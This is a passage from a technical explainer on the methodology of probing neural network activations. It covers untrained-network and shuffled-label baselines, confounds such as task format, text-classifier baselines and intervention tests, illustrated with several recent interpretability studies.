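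Zhang and Bowman suggested that, given enough data, the classifier could identify the surrounding words from the untrained activations and memorise which tags went with which combinations. To test this, they trained classifiers to predict a neighbouring word, out of about 1,000, from the activation at a given position. The classifiers were more accurate on the untrained network's activations than on those of any trained network. Training had made the neighbouring words harder to recover, but it had made the grammar easier to learn from few examples.

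The way they initialised the network makes this result less surprising. They drew the weights uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 and set all biases to zero, so the LSTM's gates, which control how much information it keeps, stay close to one half. At each step, the first layer's memory therefore keeps about half of its previous contents and adds a nearly linear function of the new word. The activation is roughly a sum of random word vectors in which older words contribute less, so a classifier can identify the last few words quite easily.

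Their classifiers had a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Hewitt and Liang later found that probes of this kind can memorise labels for far more words than linear probes can, so a linear probe might have shown a wider gap between trained and untrained networks even with all the data. Still, an untrained baseline measured at only one probe training-set size can make training the network look almost irrelevant or very important, depending on the size.

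### A hundred random networks per task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025, turned the comparison into a formal test. Each of its three probing experiments compared one trained model with 100 random versions of it, so the smallest possible *p*-value was about 0.01.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At every layer of BERT, a probe classified each sentence from its average token activation and was scored by ten-fold cross-validation. Probes on every layer of the trained model scored well above chance, but their scores were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes on models with random weights. The trained model's advantage did tend to grow towards the later layers.

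This result shows that beating 50% on this task is no evidence of learned sentiment, but BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Averaging over tokens favours a word-count strategy, which random embeddings support almost as well as trained ones when the test and training sentences share vocabulary. Also, with 1,000 test sentences, an accuracy near 70% has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points from sampling error alone, so the test could have missed a small advantage from training.

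The second experiment trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in 500 news sentences. Accuracy in the trained BERT peaked in the middle layers, the only ones where it significantly exceeded accuracy in the random models. The trained model's margin over the random models was much smaller than its margin over a baseline that always predicts the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the word's identity, and it survives a pass through random layers.

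In the third experiment, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Pythia-160M's activations, averaged over the tokens in each place's name. The random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings and had new weights only in the transformer blocks. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (*R*² ≈ 0.45), roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. In the random versions, *R*² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random versions.

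A difference of 25 standard deviations may still be small in absolute terms, because the unit here is the spread among random networks, which can be very small when *R*² is an average over many places. The paper describes the trained blocks' improvement as slight. It concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry of its embeddings, but to support that, the final layers have to beat the embeddings as well as the random blocks. Beating the random blocks isn't enough, because they make the coordinates harder to read. A network that only copied its embeddings from layer to layer would keep an *R*² of 0.45 and easily beat the random versions.

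### A molecule generator with no measurable gain

Probes can pass every earlier test and still show no effect of training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) studied SynFlowNet, a network that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. Training rewarded the network for molecules that score highly on a standard measure of drug-likeness. The researchers trained linear probes on its 256-coordinate activations for 32,054 molecules to predict 11 properties, including size, polarity and the presence of halogen atoms.

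The probes had about 25,600 training molecules, or 100 per coordinate, so they could not have separated the labels by chance. They also did well on new molecules, with an *R*² of 0.996 for size and an AUC of 1.000 for halogens. For the yes-or-no properties, probes trained on shuffled labels had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.52, as expected from guessing.

A S and colleagues then created the same architecture with random weights and repeated the procedure. The untrained network's *R*² was within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property. For drug-likeness, which the training rewarded, *R*² was 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. For molecular size, the untrained network scored slightly higher.

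This is probably because each property follows directly from the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input. On all 11 properties, a probe on atom counts and standard chemical fingerprints, without a network, also beat the trained network or came within 0.036 of it.

The control used a single random network, so it does not show how much the scores would vary from one initialisation to another. It also used only a random split into training and test molecules. On a harder split, where no test molecule shared its basic skeleton with a training molecule, the trained network did better relative to the fingerprints, but A S and colleagues did not run the untrained network on that split. A later comparison could therefore still find some advantage for training, though the high scores are not evidence of one.

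### Properties that training clearly makes readable

In other cases, probes do much better on the trained network than on an untrained one. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked whether language models learn who did what to whom. The sentences "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain the same words, so token embeddings alone cannot distinguish the roles, and a network has to combine words with their positions.

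Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small language models on Wikipedia text. The models then had to mark the words in a sentence that answered a question such as "Who took a walk?". The transformer blocks stayed frozen in two conditions, with trained weights in one and random weights in the other. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over five runs, which measure the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer. The last column gives the scores when all weights could adapt to the task.

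| Weights in the blocks | Random blocks | Trained blocks | All weights adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Trained blocks score 12 to 19 points higher than random ones, while scores varied between runs by less than one point. Larger random networks scored barely higher than small ones, so the growth in the second column of scores comes from training, not additional width.

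In both frozen conditions, Griffiths and Musolesi let the token embeddings adapt to the task, so the readout was not an ordinary linear probe. They did this because a marker separated the question from the sentence, and the models had never seen it used that way. Even the smallest model therefore had nearly 4 million adjustable weights. The embeddings could also adapt with random blocks, so this cannot by itself explain the gap, but adapted embeddings may work better with trained blocks. In a stricter version where only the marker's vector and the readout could change, the contribution of the trained blocks was statistically significant in the two largest models (*p* = 0.004 and *p* = 0.002).

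Griffiths and Musolesi also fitted probes directly to the trained models before any adaptation and obtained F1 scores between 10 and 26. They take these scores as confirmation that the models already encoded the roles. This is weaker evidence than the table, because the experiment compared the models with their adapted versions, and random networks can produce scores well above zero.

### Following a property through training

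Testing a series of checkpoints gives more detail than comparing two endpoints. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used the public training checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B. They gave the model nine short sentences and added a large vector to the activations of every token in one of them. They then used a linear probe at the end of the prompt to identify the altered sentence, a task with a chance accuracy of 11.1%.

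When the model's weights were still random, the probe was right in 37.2% of held-out trials, compared with 11.3% when the labels were shuffled. Beating the shuffled-label control therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned to track disturbances in its own activations. The probe reached 98.3% after 8.4 billion tokens of training and 99.1% in the released base model. The random network already accounted for 26 of the 87 points above chance at 8.4 billion tokens.

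Each probe had 288 training trials for 5,120 coordinates, so only its held-out scores are informative. Rubin and colleagues chose the layer and the strength of the added vector after looking at a wider range of settings. This choice may have raised the scores somewhat, but it could hardly explain a rise from 37% to 98%.

Another experiment used three separately initialised random networks and a stronger disturbance, with the question and instructions removed. Probes identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time directly after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. When nothing had been altered, the probes scored 11.5% and 10.9%. Random attention layers can evidently carry this kind of information across at least 256 tokens.

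Checkpoints can also show that a property becomes readable to a probe long before the model can report it. At 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was almost perfect, but the model's answers about which sentence had changed were right 11.1% of the time, exactly chance level. In the released base model, 89.6% of the answers were right, though the probe's score had barely changed.

### When the untrained network does as well

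A probe predicts drug-likeness as well from the untrained SynFlowNet as from the trained one. The trained network therefore contains the information, but the probe's score is not evidence that training put it there. Training did change the network, since the trained version generates molecules with high rewards and the untrained version cannot. A S and colleagues conclude that these probes are insensitive to whatever caused that difference.

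If an untrained network already gives an *R*² of 0.996, a trained network can add at most 0.004. A harder test can separate the two. Zhang and Bowman's trained and untrained networks scored about the same when the probe was trained on all the labelled sentences, but far apart when it was trained on 1% of them. A researcher can also test on words or topics that are absent from the training data, where memorising word identities doesn't help. Description length, described in the previous section, combines scores at several training-set sizes into one number.

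Training can even lower a probe's score on information the network uses. A language model needs information about neighbouring words to work out the grammar of a sentence, but can then discard some of the details. If Zhang and Bowman had probed only for neighbouring words, they would have found that training removed information.

### Differences in scale and rank

The two networks may also differ substantially in ways that have little to do with the property being probed. Ten random ReLU layers, for example, map two perpendicular inputs to activations with a cosine of 0.87, according to the cosine formula. If each layer preserves the activations' length, the distance between them shrinks to 36% of the distance between the inputs.

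To give these activations the same difference in scores as before, a probe needs weights about 2.8 times as large, which makes a penalty on squared weights nearly eight times as large. A penalty tuned on the trained network could therefore worsen the probe's performance on the untrained one and make training look more useful than it was. Tuning the penalty separately for each network avoids this problem, and standardising the activations at least reduces it. The angles shrink more slowly in networks with residual connections, such as transformers.

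Activations from random weights can also differ in rank from those of the trained network, and therefore in their capacity to fit arbitrary labels, which is another reason to compare only held-out scores. Held-out scores still depend on how the variance is spread, because a probe learns from fewer examples when most of the variance lies in a few directions, as the earlier calculation for the mean-difference probe showed. This alone may give a trained network an advantage, even on properties it has no particular reason to represent. Running the same comparison on several unrelated properties would help detect such a general advantage.

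The formal test cannot make this distinction. Its null hypothesis is that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the random networks' scores. Training changes the weights in many ways, and a small *p* shows that some of those changes helped the probe, but not which ones.

### The choice of null changes the answer

Different baselines can support seemingly opposite conclusions about the same activations, because each makes a different comparison. In Pythia-160M, a probe predicts place coordinates better than guessing from the embeddings onwards. Compared with a network that has trained embeddings but random blocks, the model has a clear advantage only in the final layers. A completely random network would probably do much worse, because its vectors for the tokens in new place names would be unrelated to geography. Against that baseline, the trained model would appear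 to have learned geography at every layer.

Some "random" baselines contain no network. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) trains a probe to recognise time, space, causality and character in fiction. As a control, it replaces BERT's activations with random vectors of the same dimension and variance. These vectors carry no information about the text, so a probe trained on them cannot beat chance on new examples. The control therefore rules out much the same thing as shuffled labels do. An untrained BERT would be a stricter baseline, because it would let the probe use the identity of each word.

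*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations as another null that takes little compute. These rotations cannot test a linear probe, because it performs equally well on the rotated and original activations. If a rotation *R* turns each activation *x* into *Rx*, the weight vector *Rw* gives the same scores as *w* did before. It also has the same length, so a penalty on squared weights does not change the result. Rotations are useful for testing claims about individual coordinates, such as the claim that a particular neuron responds to a concept, because a rotation spreads each neuron's activity across many coordinates.

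The untrained baseline's score also depends on the scale of the random weights. In Zhang and Bowman's LSTM, small weights made old words fade gradually, which kept the last few easy to read. With weights three times as large, the same network would tend to amplify and scramble its earlier inputs, and the baseline would probably score lower. Using the initialisation from which training started shows what training changed, which is the most natural question. If the trained network's exact starting weights are available, a probe on them shows what training changed in that particular network, and probes on other random networks show how much the result depends on the random draw.

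## Separations that pass both controls and still mislead

Suppose a probe predicts a label well on new examples, falls to chance when the labels are shuffled, and does much worse on an untrained network. The label is then related to the activations, and training has made it easier to predict from them. But the probe may be detecting something other than the concept the label is named after. Neither control rules this out, because shuffling the labels or randomising the weights affects a confound as much as the concept. In the earlier example where every false sentence contains a negation, a probe can pass both controls even if the network represents negation but not truth.

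### A perfect probe for reasoning mode

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined such a case in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They asked whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction (deriving what must follow from premises), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (looking for the best explanation) differently. As is common in this field, they took each kind of reasoning from a different benchmark: 250 logic problems from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, 250 science questions from ARC-Challenge for induction, and 250 items from αNLI for abduction, in which the model chooses the hypothesis that best explains two observations.

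They trained logistic regression on the activation at the prompt's last token and scored it by five-fold cross-validation. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave *p* < 0.0002, about the smallest value possible with that number of shuffles. The three classes also formed clearly separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot.

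Neither the probes' capacity nor the search over 41 layers can explain the 100% score, which was measured on held-out examples. A perfect fit to the training data would have meant nothing, because each probe had about 600 training examples in 5,120 coordinates.

### Tests for format

The label and the benchmark are the same variable, since every deductive question comes from LogiQA and every LogiQA question counts as deductive. Sahoo and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the benchmark, and it also reached 100%, which was guaranteed because it had the same labels under different names.

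The benchmarks differ in format as well as in reasoning. Questions in αNLI have two answer options, while those in the other two have four. Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, and they take this as partial separation, but 33.3% is chance for three classes. The reported figure is probably a mistake, because the number of options should allow 66.7%. Two options always mean αNLI, and guessing between the other two benchmarks is right half the time.

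When the test included only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options, the probe still separated them almost perfectly. The number of options is not the only possible cue. LogiQA questions include a passage to reason about and ARC questions are about science, so vocabulary alone could separate them.

The paper's main evidence is a residual test. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, and they concluded that format explains the entire separation.

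That conclusion is too strong. The benchmark and the reasoning mode are the same variable, so the regression removes nearly all of the difference between the three modes' average activations. When balanced classes have the same average, the best logistic fit is *w* = 0, because the slope of the loss at that point is proportional to the difference between the averages. The test would have reduced the probe to chance even if the activations genuinely represented reasoning mode. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. The probe would probably still do well after that, since it could separate two benchmarks with the same number of options.

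The study shows that this dataset cannot provide evidence for a representation of reasoning mode. Qwen3-14B may still have one, even though the title and abstract suggest that the probe detects only format.

### What an untrained network would have shown

Sahoo and colleagues did not test a probe on an untrained network. All their prompts end the same way, so in a random network the last token's activation could differ between questions only because attention brings in information from the rest of the prompt, including which words it contains. The benchmarks use such different words that a probe on an untrained network might score far above 33.3%. A score near 100% would have shown that the separation does not require training.

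But even in the trained model, the probe was near chance in the early layers, so the cues may be hard to read at the last token until trained attention has moved them there. If so, an untrained network might have scored much lower than the trained one, and the result would have passed both controls. The difference would then exist because training made the benchmark easier to identify, which is not evidence about reasoning.

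### Behaviour and steering

Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether the model reasons differently in each mode. They wrote a description of each mode and used the model's last-layer activations to find the description most similar to each written answer. This description matched the intended mode in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They infer that the model uses largely the same strategy in every mode. The result is about five standard deviations above chance, so the answers are somewhat related to the intended modes, but similarity to a short description is a crude measure of how a model reasons.

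Finally, they had the model retry up to 15 questions it had got wrong, while adding to its activations a vector pointing from one mode's average activation towards another's. It answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% when they added random vectors of the same length instead. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well, so *p* = 6/21, or 0.286.

Without the comparison to random directions, the 40% would have looked like a real effect of steering. But with 15 questions, a success rate near 32% has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It also measured whether answers became correct, which is only indirectly related to reasoning mode. Adding vectors for two different modes at once made the output incoherent every time, but so did adding pairs of random vectors.

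### A classifier that sees only the text

A simple check for confounds is to train a classifier on the text itself, with the same training and test split. Most studies use TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. Sahoo and colleagues did not report such a classifier, but on their benchmarks it would probably have scored close to 100%.

The text baseline can be far above chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probes for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning tasks by difficulty, from recalling facts upwards. Guessing gives 16.7% accuracy, but a classifier using only TF-IDF features, which are weighted word counts, reaches 73%. A probe with 75% accuracy would score far above a shuffled-label control but only two percentage points above the text baseline.

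*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that its probes consistently beat shuffled labels but do not beat a text classifier in some models and layers.

A probe can beat the text baseline simply because the baseline is a poor classifier. Activations contain no more information than the text, so a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), a probe for a persona's nationality scored 96.8% in cross-validation, while the text baseline scored 37.1%. Shuffled labels gave 49.9%, so the text baseline was well below chance. This can happen when near-identical texts with opposite labels are split between the training and test sets, and it is a reason to check the baseline before comparing a probe with it.

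### Subtracting the text baseline

Subtracting the text classifier's score from the probe's may not isolate the network's contribution. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tested this approach on benchmark contamination, where a model's training data include the questions later used to test it. If a model retains some trace of texts it has seen, a probe might tell them from unseen ones.

On WikiMIA, a dataset often used for this purpose, a classifier that used only surface features scored 85.5% to 85.6%. The dataset's seen and unseen texts come from different periods, so they differ in topic and vocabulary. On two better-matched sets of seen and unseen texts from the Pile, a large public training corpus, the surface classifier scored 49.0% to 52.1%, about chance.

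Subtraction was unreliable even as a statistical test. Braun simulated 96-dimensional activations with no trace of contamination, then tested whether the best layer's probe beat the surface classifier by more than chance would explain. A correct test should give a false positive at most 5% of the time.

| Surface features | Surface classifier's accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
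| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

The surface classifier gets worse as the number of features grows, because it estimates more weights from the same examples. The earlier formula for the held-out accuracy of a mean-difference probe shows the same decline. A probe can therefore appear to find something beyond the text only because the surface classifier had too many features.

Braun's method instead tests how separation changes from layer to layer. It adds up the probe accuracies *A*ₗ with weights *v*ₗ that sum to zero, so the surface classifier's accuracy *S*, which is the same for every layer, cancels:

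Σ *v*ₗ(*A*ₗ − *S*) = Σ *v*ₗ*A*ₗ.

Surface differences between texts can become easier or harder for a probe to detect in deeper layers. Braun estimates this effect by splitting unseen texts into two groups that differ in surface features about as much as the seen and unseen texts do. In small Pythia models, the accuracy of probes that separated such groups varied by up to 29.1 percentage points across layers. Subtracting these accuracies layer by layer kept the false alarm rate near 5% in simulations where it otherwise reached 72%.

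The corrected method found no contamination signal in any of four comparisons on the Pile. It returned no verdict for WikiMIA because the surface differences were too large.

Braun then tested models whose developers had deliberately added a random part of a benchmark to the training data, 7 or 50 times. Random selection makes the seen and unseen questions alike on average, and the surface classifier scored only 50.8 to 51.5%. One of four comparisons gave *p* = 0.0075, but it came from the model trained on 7 copies, not 50. The correction also varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much between random splits as the statistic did under shuffled labels. Once Braun included this uncertainty, *p* rose to 0.0745.

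The method therefore found no clear trace even in a model that had trained on the questions 50 times. In simulations, it detected an effect 80% of the time when accuracy rose by about one to two percentage points from the embedding layer to the best layer, so it may have missed a smaller effect.

### Shuffling within matched groups

A shuffled-label control can preserve a known confound if the labels are shuffled within groups that share it. Suppose a dataset has 200 true and 200 false sentences, and "not" appears in 180 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones. A probe that detects only "not" is right 90% of the time. If we shuffle all the labels together, the control scores 50%, and the probe's 90% looks impressive. If we instead shuffle the labels separately for sentences with and without "not", 180 of the 200 sentences with "not" are still labelled false in every shuffle. A probe trained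 on these labels can also score about 90%, so the real probe has to score higher than that to show evidence of detecting anything beyond negation.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of shuffle on the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M, which has one row of 768 numbers for each token. The model scores a possible next token by multiplying its row with the final activation. The researchers trained probes to recognise 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals, from these rows. They shuffled labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length, row size, spacing and character type.

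The median accuracy, averaged over members and non-members of each category, rose from 49.9% at random initialisation to 87.4% by the end of training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, all 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of their matched shuffles. Token frequency and the other matched features therefore cannot explain the result.

However, the matched shuffles did not reveal leakage from words with variants, such as "dog" and "Dog", in both the training and test data. The shuffles assigned labels to tokens individually, so variants of a word no longer shared a label. About 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a variant in the training data. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the final median fell only slightly, to 84.1%. But one category, nouns for relations, fell to 50% at every checkpoint. Its 24 tokens came from only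 14 words, so its earlier success came from leakage.

Matching also controls only for the features the researcher thinks of. In the reasoning study, shuffling within groups with the same number of options would mix the labels of LogiQA and ARC. A probe would still separate the real labels much more accurately than the shuffled ones, but vocabulary could explain the difference. Matching on the benchmark would leave nothing to shuffle, since each benchmark has only one label.

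### Test data that break the confound

Researchers can also test the probe on examples where the concept and the suspected cue don't match. For a probe trained on the sentences above, these would be true sentences that contain "not" and false sentences that don't. If the probe detects only negation, it will get all of them wrong.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether activations show if a user's request requires outside information, further processing, or a change to some external system. These three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, so guessing gets all three right 12.5% of the time. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94% of the time, compared with 83 to 86% for three text classifiers.

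They then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests that the answer requires live inventory data, but the request already contains the number needed. On these requests the probe scored 60% and the text classifiers scored 36 to 39%. The probe's lead grew from about 8 percentage points to about 22, which is good evidence that it uses more than the cues available to these classifiers. But its accuracy fell by 34 points, so it probably relies partly on similar cues.

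*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) applies several of these checks to probes that classify the steps in a model's reasoning by type. It uses text classifiers, compares steps with similar vocabulary, and tests steps that contain words typical of a different type. The misleading words generally did not change the probe's classification.

A probe that fails such a test has learned the wrong cue, but the concept may still be readable from the activations. When a cue and a concept coincide in the training data, a probe can fit the labels using either one. Training a new probe on data without the confound can show whether the concept is readable. For reasoning modes, this would mean writing deductive, inductive and abductive questions on the same subjects, with the same layout and number of options.

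### Three claims about one probe

Studies often move between three claims that need different evidence.

High accuracy on new examples, compared with a shuffled-label baseline, supports the claim that a probe can predict the label from the activations. Sahoo and colleagues' 100% accuracy is excellent evidence for this. To claim that the probe predicts a particular concept, and not just the label, a study also has to address confounds.

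The claim that training made the label more predictable requires comparing the trained network with an untrained one or an earlier checkpoint, using the same inputs and a newly fitted probe for each.

A probe's accuracy cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Showing that requires an intervention on the activations. Choo and colleagues therefore say that their results do not show whether a model uses the probed information when it chooses a tool.

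He and colleagues report that by step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's own choice between singular and plural verbs was still at chance. The information was in the final activation, but the unembedding matrix did not yet map it to the right verb.

Interventions can also mislead, including the deletion of a probe's direction described earlier. Suppose two coordinates both contain the label and the probe uses the first. Deleting that coordinate leaves the label readable from the second. If later layers use the first coordinate, performance collapses even though the label is still present. If they use the second, performance stays the same even though the network depends on the label.

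Jiang found this problem on the task of tracking bracket depth, where deleting a probe's direction reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third, but newly fitted probes read the depth as well as before. Jiang's repeated deletions, described earlier, are a better test because they also remove the directions that new probes find. In every pretrained model Jiang studied, a probe worked best several blocks after the layer where deleting its direction did the most damage, so a probe's best layer is not a reliable guide to where the network uses the information.

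Intervening on a direction does not remove a confound. If adding the direction makes a model answer as though a question had only two options, the model uses that direction, but the direction may represent the question's format rather than the kind of reasoning.

### Which comparison tests which explanation

| Explanation of the separation | Comparison that tests it | Expected result if the explanation is right |
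|---|---|---|
| Capacity: the probe can fit almost any labels | Accuracy on new examples, with real and shuffled labels | Both scores are at chance |
| Leakage or selection: related examples cross the split, or test scores influenced the choice of probe | Splits and shuffles that keep related examples together, with every choice repeated in each shuffle, or a fresh test set | The advantage over shuffled labels disappears |
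| Input information kept by random weights | A new probe on an untrained network with the same inputs | The untrained network does about as well |
| Confound: another property varies with the label | A text classifier, shuffles within matched groups, and test data that break the confound | The text classifier or matched shuffles do about as well, or the probe fails on the new test data |
| Learned structure: training made the concept itself readable | Trained and untrained networks compared on data without the confound, with related examples kept together | The trained network keeps a clear lead |
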